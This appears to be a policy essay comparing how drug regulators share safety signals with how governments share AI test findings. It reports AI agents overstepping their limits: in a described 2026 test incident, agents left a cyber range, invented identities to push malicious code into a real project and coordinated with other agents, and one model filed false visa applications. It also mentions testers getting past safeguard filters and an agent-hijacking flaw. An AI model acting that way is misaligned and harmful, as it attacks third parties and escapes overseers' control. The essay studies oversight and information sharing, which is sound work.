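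In November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia. Its concern was "considerably reduced", and it said the RECORD trial did not confirm the signal from 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). Two years later the FDA (2015) ended the remaining special controls.

The numbers had barely changed, but the FDA now had more confidence in them. That was a legitimate reason to reconsider, because its main objection to RECORD had been how events were counted. The combined result would have met the standard the FDA proposed for new diabetes drugs in 2008, which required a trial after approval to rule out an increase of more than 30 per cent. For heart attacks alone, though, the new interval still included a 43 per cent increase. Within weeks, Nissen attacked the decision in a *BMJ* article, *Rosiglitazone: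 a case of regulatory hubris* (2013).

The new count also did not show whether any patients would do better on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone, which was what the EMA's advisers had asked. The RECORD trial compared rosiglitazone only with two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea.

According to the EMA, the company did not apply to renew its European authorisation, which expired in July 2015 while still suspended. European regulators therefore never reconsidered their decision.

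Later research has not clearly settled which side was right. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used individual patients' records from 33 trials with 21,156 participants. In those records, rosiglitazone was associated with a 33 per cent higher risk of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure and death, according to Caffrey's *Look at Avandia Data Shows Stronger Link to Heart Problems* (2020), which concludes that the researchers who first raised the alarm were probably right. But heart failure stood out in the results, and regulators had known about that risk since 2000. The evidence on heart attacks was weaker, and the estimates shrank when the researchers added trials that had only summary figures, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared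 data*.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine and the age limits

In March 2021 European regulators received reports of unusual blood clots with low platelet levels in people who had been given AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Belgium's regulator confirmed the signal on 12 March and led the assessment for PRAC, the EU's drug-safety committee. The EU countries shared this committee, a single licence for the vaccine and a database of reports, but their vaccination programmes set very different limits on its use.

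| Country | Who could routinely get the vaccine in late April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Nobody |
| Sweden, Finland | People aged 65 and over |
| Germany, Italy | People aged 60 and over |
| France | People aged 55 and over |
| Belgium | People aged 41 and over, lowered from 56 on 24 April |
| Britain (outside the EU) | People aged 30 and over, raised to 40 in May |

Most of these limits came before any common analysis. The European Commission asked the EMA for one on 9 April, and the agency published its *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) two weeks later. The agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults of all ages, and that the benefits grew with age and with the infection rate. The estimated risk of a clot was about 1 in 100,000.

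EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* used monthly rates of 55, 401 and 886 infections per 100,000 people, based on recent European experience. EMA's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) assumed that the vaccine was 80 per cent effective for four months. At the middle rate, 100,000 unvaccinated people would have about 1,600 infections in that time. If all of those infected would otherwise have suffered the outcome in question, the vaccine would prevent it in about 1,280 of them.

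A rough calculation shows why age matters so much. Before vaccination, COVID-19 killed roughly 20 per 100,000 people diagnosed in their twenties and 2,000 per 100,000 in their sixties. Of the 79 British clot patients reported by the end of March, 19 had died, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *AstraZeneca Vaccine and Blood Clots*. At that fatality rate, one clot per 100,000 vaccinations means 0.24 deaths per 100,000.

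| Infections per 100,000 a month | COVID-19 deaths prevented per 100,000 vaccinated, twenties | The same, sixties | Deaths from clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| 401 | 0.26 | 26 | 0.24 |
| 886 | 0.57 | 57 | 0.24 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine is clearly worth having at every infection rate. For people in their twenties, it causes more deaths than it prevents when infections are rare, roughly as many at the middle rate, and fewer at the high rate. The table leaves out hospital stays, long illness and the protection of other people, all of which favour vaccination. It also applies the average clot risk to everyone, although the reports suggested a higher risk in younger adults. The EMA modelled its charts on those of the Winton Centre in Cambridge, which estimated in April 2021 that at a low infection rate the vaccine would prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions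 per 100,000 people in their twenties and cause 1.1 serious clots. For people in their sixties, the figures were 14.1 and 0.2.

The choice also depended on which other vaccines a country had. Someone who could have a different vaccine a month later would gain only one month's protection by taking AstraZeneca's now. At the middle infection rate, that month of protection would prevent about 0.06 deaths per 100,000 people in their twenties, well below the 0.24 deaths per 100,000 from clots. Among people in their sixties, it would prevent 6.4 deaths per 100,000. So a country with a good supply of other vaccines could reasonably limit AstraZeneca's to older people. Denmark went further because its epidemic was under control, it had other vaccines, and it had already vaccinated many of its oldest people.

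Local conditions do not explain every limit, though. Sweden had one of the highest infection rates in the EU that April, which was a reason to set a lower age limit than Germany's, but it set a higher one. This perhaps did little harm at first, because the doses withheld from younger Swedes could go to older ones who were still waiting. But the ten-year gap between Sweden's limit and France's seems to reflect different levels of caution more than different circumstances.

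These countries' decisions were compatible with the EMA's, because whether a vaccine may be sold is a separate question from whether a public programme should offer it. The agency said national authorities could consider supply and the benefit to the whole population. Norway's member of the EMA committee agreed with the April opinion, and the Norwegian government still dropped the vaccine from its programme in May. AstraZeneca gave up the vaccine's European licence in 2024, after newer vaccines had replaced it.

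### Ixchiq

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. It is made by the French company Valneva and contains a weakened live virus. In 2025, some older people became seriously ill after receiving it, several of them on the French island of Réunion during a large outbreak.

At first the regulators acted at almost the same time. On 7 May 2025 the EMA told doctors to stop giving the chikungunya vaccine to people aged 65 and over while PRAC investigated. Two days later the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. By then the FDA knew of 17 serious cases worldwide, two of them fatal. PRAC lifted the European restriction in July but advised that people of any age be vaccinated only where the risk of chikungunya was significant. The FDA lifted its pause in early August with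 similar advice.

On 22 August the FDA suspended the American licence altogether, citing further serious cases. The EU licence stayed in force.

Differences in local benefit and risk explain part of this. Réunion had tens of thousands of infections, whereas most Americans would be exposed to the virus only when travelling. The legal position also differed, since the FDA had granted accelerated approval based on antibody levels and was still waiting for proof that the vaccine prevented disease. But an American and a German of the same age, both about to spend a month in the same outbreak, would have the same benefits and risks from the vaccine, and after August only the German could get Ixchiq at home. Both could get a second chikungunya vaccine that contained no live virus, which makes the FDA's decision easier to defend but doesn't explain why the agencies decided differently. They must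 also have disagreed about how much risk to accept, and critics of the FDA's new leadership suspected it of a general hostility to vaccines.

Valneva withdrew its American licence application in January 2026. This ended the dispute in the United States without either agency having persuaded the other.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and linked it to autism. The FDA announced the same day that it would start changing the label. The EMA said the next day that no new evidence required changing its advice, which allows paracetamol in pregnancy when needed, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. The WHO said there was no conclusive evidence of a link with autism.

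Some studies had found an association, but women take paracetamol for fever, infection and pain, which might themselves affect a pregnancy, and parents pass on genes as well as habits. *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability* (Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) examined almost 2.5 million Swedish children. Across the whole group, autism was 5 per cent more common after exposure. When the researchers compared siblings, one exposed and one not, the difference disappeared (ratio 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04). A weakness of the study is that only about 7.5 per cent of the mothers had a recorded use of paracetamol. The true share was surely higher, and counting users as non-users tends to hide an effect. Even so, this error would have to be large to conceal a major cause of autism.

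In its own letter to doctors, the FDA said that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies had contrary findings. It suggested that doctors consider using less paracetamol for minor fevers, but noted that the drug was still the safest non-prescription painkiller and fever remedy in pregnancy. This is close to the EMA's scientific position. The sharp disagreement was between the President and the regulators, including his own. Politics therefore explains the episode better than any difference in data or scientific method. A foreign regulator that heard only the White House announcement would have badly misjudged what the FDA's scientists believed.

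### How often regulators disagree about warnings

Well-known disputes are a poor guide to how often regulators disagree. *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry and colleagues, 2019) systematically compared the safety advisories that regulators in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States published from 2007 to 2016. It matched advisories about the same drug and the same harm, then counted how many of the four regulators had issued one. Of some 680 safety concerns, only about one in ten led to an advisory in all four countries.

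That level of agreement is very low. If four regulators each tossed a coin over every concern, all four would issue warnings on 1 in 15 of the concerns that drew any warning. By comparison, the FDA and the EMA agreed on more than 90 per cent of the applications for new medicines that they analysed jointly.

The count probably exaggerates how often regulators disagree about the risk itself. A regulator may have changed the label without publishing an advisory, or the label may have carried the warning from the start. Some regulators also publish more advisories than others. These distinctions matter less to a doctor in a country with no advisory, because few doctors reread the label of a drug they already prescribe. The study also could not show which regulator was right. A regulator that warns about everything will miss few dangers, but doctors may stop reading its advisories.

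### Settling a disagreement inside the EU

EU law has a procedure, called a referral, for resolving such differences between member states. Under Article 31 of Directive 2001/83/EC, a member state, the Commission or the company can refer a question about a medicine when the interests of the Union are at stake. If the question arises from safety monitoring, PRAC examines it. A planned suspension can start an urgent review under Article 107i.

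The next step after PRAC's recommendation depends on who licensed the medicines. If at least one has an EU-wide licence, the recommendation goes to the EMA's main committee on human medicines, and the Commission then issues a binding decision. If national authorities licensed them all, the recommendation goes to a coordination group with a member from each state. If the group agrees unanimously, every state carries out the result on a common timetable. Otherwise, the majority's position goes to the Commission, whose decision also binds the states that voted against that position.

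In 2013, the French regulator, ANSM, decided to suspend Diane 35, an acne treatment that many French women took as a contraceptive, after linking it to four deaths from blood clots in 25 years. The decision led to an urgent referral, in which PRAC concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for certain women with acne, provided that doctors followed stricter conditions. The other states outvoted France, and the Commission made the result binding in July. The drug was back in French pharmacies in January 2014.

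A referral can also favour the state that wants stricter action. In early September 2010, Britain's regulator said that rosiglitazone "no longer has a place on the UK market" and that it had put this view robustly to the EMA, according to *BMJ Recommends Pulling Avandia*. The EMA's review followed a related procedure because rosiglitazone had an EU-wide licence, and it took place before PRAC existed. It took 76 days from start to recommendation, which removed the drug from every member state.

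### Disagreements between sovereign regulators

No committee can overrule the FDA or the EMA, and even regulators that assess a new drug together make their own final decisions. In the Access Consortium, the authorities of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide up the review of an application and question each other's findings. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, say joint review makes matching decisions more likely. That is plausible, since each authority has to answer the others' objections before deciding, but decisions may also match because companies choose their more straightforward drugs for joint review.

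When two sovereign regulators have acted differently on the same drug, new data may lead them to agree, as the FDA hoped when it ordered the second look at the RECORD trial. Often, though, the manufacturer has already lost most of its sales and has little reason to pay for the trial that would show which regulator was right, so the question can stay open long after the drug has left the market. This is more or less what happened with rosiglitazone in Europe.

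Regulators can also publish their reasons. The FDA's leaders explained their rosiglitazone decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the EMA released its assessment report. Neither publication changed the other agency's decision. But together they allowed outsiders such as Pouwels and van Grootheest to see that the agencies disagreed about whether any patient should take the drug. The official explanation, that the agencies had different legal powers, left out this disagreement.

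## How AI test findings cross borders now

Unlike drug regulators, who routinely exchange evidence but sometimes act on it differently, governments that test AI models have no routine for sharing what they find. Findings from one country can reach another through an agreement between Britain and the United States, a ten-member network of public bodies, the company that made the model, or publication. As far as outsiders can tell, the agreement and the network have mainly been used to share testing methods and a few joint results. The most worrying findings have gone to the companies and then to the public.

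### The memorandum between Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The full text does not seem to be public, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it. The two countries' testing institutes, both new at the time, intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do research together, look into exchanging staff and share information across all their activities. They also planned to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

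The announcements made the agreement sound more ambitious. In *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the US Department of Commerce promised that the countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models, which would include a finding that a model is dangerous. AISI added that the institutes would share access to models.

However, the British summary makes sharing subject to "national laws and regulations, and contracts". AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and if one of those agreements requires AISI to keep its results confidential, the memorandum does not override it. The FDA, by contrast, can warn foreign regulators without a drug company's consent. AISI's detailed testing agreements do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often they would prevent a warning.

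The summary describes what the partners intend to do. It mentions no duty to pass on a finding, no deadline for doing so, and no procedure for resolving a disagreement.

Computing's *UK and USA sign joint agreement on AI safety* reported that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the US National Security Agency. (Computing dates that relationship to before the Second World War, but the agreement behind it dates from 1946 and the National Security Agency was founded in 1952.) Neither government made the comparison in its announcement. The comparison fits in that two close allies would be exchanging sensitive technical material. But intelligence agencies mostly collect their own information, so their governments can decide between themselves what to exchange, whereas AISI gets its access from private companies, which can end it.

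The two governments returned to the subject in a broad technology agreement, signed on 18 September 2025, that also covers nuclear power and quantum computing. One clause of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom commits the institutes to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The clause does not mention sharing test results or access to unreleased models. The agreement creates no legal obligations and leaves earlier ones unaffected, so the 2024 terms presumably still apply, but the emphasis had moved from sharing information about risks to measuring models well.

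### What the two institutes have tested together

The institutes soon went beyond the memorandum's requirements by running their first two joint tests on models that developers had not yet released.

| Published | Testers | What they tested | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AISI and its US counterpart | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Results for the named model |
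| December 2024 | AISI and its US counterpart | OpenAI's o1, before release | Results for the named model |
| September 2025 | AISI and CAISI, working with the developers | Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and ChatGPT Agent | Weaknesses in outline, with the companies' responses |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot | Scores for Kimi K3 |

The 2024 tests are the clearest known cases of British and American officials jointly learning about unreleased models. The public reports came out only after the models went on sale, so for a few weeks the two governments had information that others lacked.

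The work published in 2025 was about weaknesses rather than capabilities. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and CAISI attacked successive versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. They found several ways to get past the filters, including methods that worked on almost any request, and Anthropic changed the filters' design. CAISI also found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of a user's session and impersonated the user. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

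In these cases the testers took their findings directly to the company that could act on them, and no government had to order anything. This works well for faults that a company is able and willing to repair. It would work less well for a dangerous capability, such as skill at planning cyberattacks, which a company cannot remove in a day and may be selling as a useful feature.

Kimi K3 is the only Chinese model in the table. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one test measured whether a model given a software vulnerability can build a complete working attack from it. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models, which were unnamed.

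The two governments could easily publish this result because it was reassuring and made American companies look good. It is little evidence of what they would do with a joint finding that an American model was dangerous. The result also came as the gap was narrowing. Earlier that summer, AISI had found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models (which anyone can download), had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

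### The International Network

Britain and the United States also belong to a larger group, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member, so members cannot use the group to warn the Chinese government about a Chinese model.

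The Network has run three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and the summer of 2025. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest, which tested AI agents, models that use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Nine of the ten members took part, and the United States is not on the list of participants.

Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages and checked whether the agents behaved safely. In English, the agents did so about 40 per cent of the time. Even the best combinations of model and risk had pass rates of only 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise that used conversations. AISI cautions that the exercises covered different models and topics, and that the dataset was small.

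These results would have been a serious finding about a named product, but the published account calls the models A and B, so a government outside the exercise could not tell whose product had failed. The participants knew, so they did share evidence of danger among themselves. They had also agreed in advance that the results were secondary to the methods.

The participants used two other models to mark the agents' behaviour, and people then marked the same behaviour. One model's marks differed from the people's in about 23 per cent of cases and the other's in about 28 per cent, and in most languages the models were more lenient. A government that received only a pass rate from abroad would therefore need to ask who or what had done the marking.

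Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which it, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on existing public problems. They gave the agents ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. When they doubled that limit, the models solved almost no more tasks. They also found that bugs in the test environment had affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

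The result on token limits did not hold for long. In 2026 AISI reported that raising computing limits changed both agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. The 2025 participants had warned that this might happen with more capable models. So if one country's testers tell another's that a model cannot do something dangerous, the second country needs to know how much computing the first country's testers allowed and when they ran the test.

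The Network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is mainly for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation, keep logs and find errors. Testers who follow the same practices will find it easier to check each other's work, much as drug regulators can pool reports because they use the same format.

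Individual members published papers alongside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and methods of their tests, but should withhold details that could help someone do harm, such as datasets on chemical weapons or successful ways of breaking a model's safeguards. This is sensible advice about what to publish, but it doesn't address what a tester should tell another government in private, whose own testers may need the withheld details to repeat the result.

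The Network's public work is therefore about methods. No public record seems to show its members using it to warn each other about a dangerous capability in a particular model. They may do so privately, and drug regulators also keep the contents of their calls secret. But drug regulators publish their rules for exchanging confidential material, and the Network apparently has not. If its ten members each made separate confidentiality promises to the others, as drug regulators do, they would need up to 90 promises.

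A wider exchange also carries risks. Thurnherr (2025) sorts the information that institutes hold into three tiers and counts results shared before a model's release among the information that institutes should not share with the Network by default. This default is reasonable because ten governments are more likely to leak than two, some members have much more experience than others in protecting secrets, and companies might stop offering early access if ten governments knew about their unreleased products. But a finding is most useful before release, when the company can still delay or change the model, and members outside the small group that tests early would learn of the danger at about the same time as the public. A default also allows exceptions, so its effect would depend heavily on who may make them and how quickly.

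Some members have added bilateral agreements. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes one that Australia and Britain announced in May. The two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks as well as testing practices, which is closer to exchanging findings of danger than anything the Network has published. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June, according to AISI.

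### AISI's incident in the summer of 2026

In late July 2026, AISI made an alarming finding about two American models during its own testing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail what happened and whom the institute told.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge. It ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, agents left the exercise and took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

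In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and some later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

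GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent), which implies that the other nine runs with such behaviour were among Mythos 5's 43 (about 21 per cent). These counts suggest that the models differ, but the true difference could be smaller. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents built on the work of others, so the runs were not independent. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs. Even if those runs were independent, by the rule of three this result is compatible with a true rate of almost 7 per cent.

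The test conditions also make the finding harder to apply elsewhere. The models were tested with their filters switched off, and ordinary customers do not get them that way. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. AISI was not certain when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

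| Date | What AISI did |
|---|---|
| 25–28 July 2026 | Agents acted outside the test without AISI noticing |
| 28 July, morning | Security staff noticed unusual data transfers, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour |
| 28 July, later | AISI cut off all users' access to the models and briefed authorities, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
| Before publication | AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the affected users |
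| 4 August | AISI published its account and a 35-page technical report |

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, which draws on the technical report, reports the 28 July briefing, and Cyber Daily gives the publication date. AISI also said it would continue to work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

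AISI mentions no American agency in its public post. It may have told CAISI privately, since Out-Law's wording doesn't rule out that it told other authorities. AISI says such evaluations had commonly given models internet access and disabled their filters, so an institute in another country could have been running a similar test that week, with the same risk to outsiders. For such an institute, a short warning on 28 July would have been more useful than a full report on 4 August. No published rule gave AISI a deadline like the one for emergency drug suspensions in the EU.

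A week is still fast for a public account of this kind. AISI frankly admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, and that nobody had been monitoring the agents in real time. It has since tightened control over internet access, begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

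The incident also led AISI to look for the same behaviour in other models. According to its list of publications, AISI reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI published this British finding about the dangers of an American model four days after news broke that Washington was trying to delay British tests.

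### The access dispute

Anthropic had already kept one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI earlier in September. It made the model available only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

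On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, not from CAISI, AISI's partner under the memorandum. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

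A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official said "because they're American companies", and added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The request followed a series of incidents that had raised concern about cybersecurity, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). One of that summer's incidents was AISI's own, but the official did not give it as a reason.

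The security argument has some force. If a new model is very good at finding weaknesses in software, whoever has it first can use it to repair their own systems before others get it. But Britain also has systems to protect, so by the same reasoning its government would want the model at least as early. The order of testing also matters less if it adds only a few days before release. In this case the companies had launched the three models before the request became public, so a British test that waited for the American one could no longer happen before release.

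AISI could presumably have tested the public versions like any other customer. But it would have lost the early access and the ability to switch off a model's filters that it has as a trusted partner. With the filters on, testers can find it hard to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to show it.

Politico's report described a White House request, not an order. Anthropic appeared to comply, while OpenAI declined to comment. Both companies had reason to take the request seriously, because the same administration had used export controls in June to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. AISI had no legal right to access, and the 2024 memorandum gave it no remedy when the White House, which was outside the partnership, interrupted the sharing that the partnership was meant to provide.

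On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the brief restriction and that developers could again give models to AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story, described the reversal as a softer stance on international AI safety. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented to Reuters. The US government seems to have published no rule preventing a similar request when the next powerful model is ready.

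AISI has continued to publish since then. On 23 October it followed up its incident with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and three days later it published two studies of biological AI tools. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that AISI's early December results showed OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beating the hardest cyber range it had built. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 had been only the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

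These results show that AISI can still test leading American models and publish unwelcome findings about them, but they do not by themselves show how early it got access. Publication warns every government at once, including those outside the Network, but criminals can read the findings too, so testers have to leave out details that a foreign colleague could use to check the result.

### Incident reports to the US government

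On 9 October 2026, two days before the Telegraph's report, a new White House task force on AI announced that companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix the causes. The task force told Axios that this was a national security obligation and not voluntary, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The immediate cause was Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 20 applications for US visas through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. The harm was therefore slight, but the government learned of the first application about five months after it was submitted.

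The requirement applies to all AI companies, but its scope is otherwise rather unclear. Aydogan describes it as covering "security incidents", while Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, refers to any instance of rogue behaviour by a company's products. A model that sends false applications to a government website would probably count under either description. Much of what testing institutes find, such as a test result showing that a model could help someone make a weapon, might count under neither, because nothing has yet happened outside the laboratory.

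The task force's statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but a foreign developer with little business in the United States would have less reason to.

The published accounts of the requirement do not mention passing reports to other countries. If the US government does not share the reports, information will flow unevenly. If AISI had another incident like the one in July, Anthropic might now have to report its model's behaviour to the US government, so American officials could learn about a British test even if AISI told them nothing. If a similar incident happened inside an American company, no known rule would require anyone to tell AISI, even if British testers were about to run the same model under the same conditions.

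### Confidential exchange under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a legal basis for this kind of exchange, which the other channels lack. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and the member states share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in countries outside the Union, but only if those regulators have signed "bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". Any exchange must also comply with the relevant international and trade agreements.

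Like the arrangements between the EMA and the FDA, this provision permits sharing but does not require it. No arrangement under it seems to be public yet. The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it may not yet have much confidential material that a foreign authority would want.

The choice of partner could also be a problem, because the provision refers to regulatory authorities and neither AISI nor its American counterpart appears to be one. European lawyers might read the term broadly enough to include a government body that only tests models. If they did not, the Commission could sign an arrangement with a British or American ministry that has regulatory powers, but the testers who needed the information would get it only if the ministry were allowed to pass it on.

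The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A company that sells such a model in both the EU and the US may therefore have to report the same event to the AI Office and to the US government. Until the two agree to compare reports, the company may be the only party that knows what it told each.

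## The argument from drug safety to AI testing, premise by premise

Governments could try to share AI test findings better by copying the system medicines regulators use to share drug-safety signals. But that system works partly because of facts about drugs, companies and governments that may not hold for AI. The argument for copying it has seven premises.

1. The authority that receives a warning can act on it.
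2. Makers must report evidence of harm to every authority in whose territory they sell.
3. The product is the same everywhere.
4. Evidence accumulates from many users.
5. Authorities trust each other's methods.
6. Telling a partner about a danger does not help an attacker.
7. States do not treat the product as a strategic asset.

If all seven premises are true, governments will protect their people better by giving one another early warnings and deciding separately what to do about them. None of the premises is perfectly true even of drugs, but a partly true premise can still support some sharing. Premises 1 to 3 affect whether a warning is useful to the country that gets it, premises 4 and 5 affect whether that country should believe it, and premises 6 and 7 affect whether another country will send it.

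### 1. The recipient can act

Most medicines regulators have the power to act on a warning from abroad, so the premise is broadly true of drugs, though some regulators in poorer countries have too few staff to use that power. In AI, the EU AI Office has this power but most testing institutes do not. If American testers told Britain's AISI that a model could help a novice make a weapon, AISI could not take the model off the British market.

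Sending AISI such findings can help protect people even if the model is not withdrawn, although a sceptic could say that it protects nobody and adds a risk of leaks. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can help British organisations defend themselves. A hospital, for example, can fix its software whether or not the model stays on sale. The benefit depends on whether the institute can quickly reach someone who can act. It usually can for cyber dangers, but if a model is unusually good at manipulating people, there may be nobody to call except the company.

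Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argue that an institute's lack of enforcement power can even be an advantage, because companies will speak more freely to a body that cannot use what they say against them. The EU AI Office does have that power, so they suggest separating the staff who receive information from the staff who enforce the law, or protecting companies that volunteer information. EU cartel law already offers similar protection by waiving the fine for the first company to hand over enough evidence of a cartel.

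This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Companies privately told both CAISI and the NSA about their models' progress on codebreaking. CAISI's own lack of powers won't much reassure a company that expects such talks to delay its product.

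### 2. Makers must report everywhere they sell

Medicines law largely avoids this problem by requiring companies to report. A company that sells a drug in both the United States and the EU must tell both regulators about an unexpected serious reaction, wherever in the world it happened, so neither regulator depends entirely on the other's willingness to share.

The equivalent duties in AI are newer and narrower. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The Chinese rule they describe requires companies to report illegal content rather than dangerous capabilities. California followed in September 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same period the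 FDA allows for an unexpected serious reaction. The White House added its own requirement in October 2026. Britain appears to have no equivalent.

Most of these duties begin only when something has happened. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that harmed or could have harmed someone, and they call a dangerous property of a system an "issue". A model's ability to plan a cyberattack is therefore an issue until someone uses it. Similarly, under California's law, a model that deceives its developer to escape control can count as a reportable incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Pistillo and Stix note that the EU AI Office can ask a developer for its evaluation results. Elsewhere, a company could probably obey all these laws without telling a foreign government what its tests had found.

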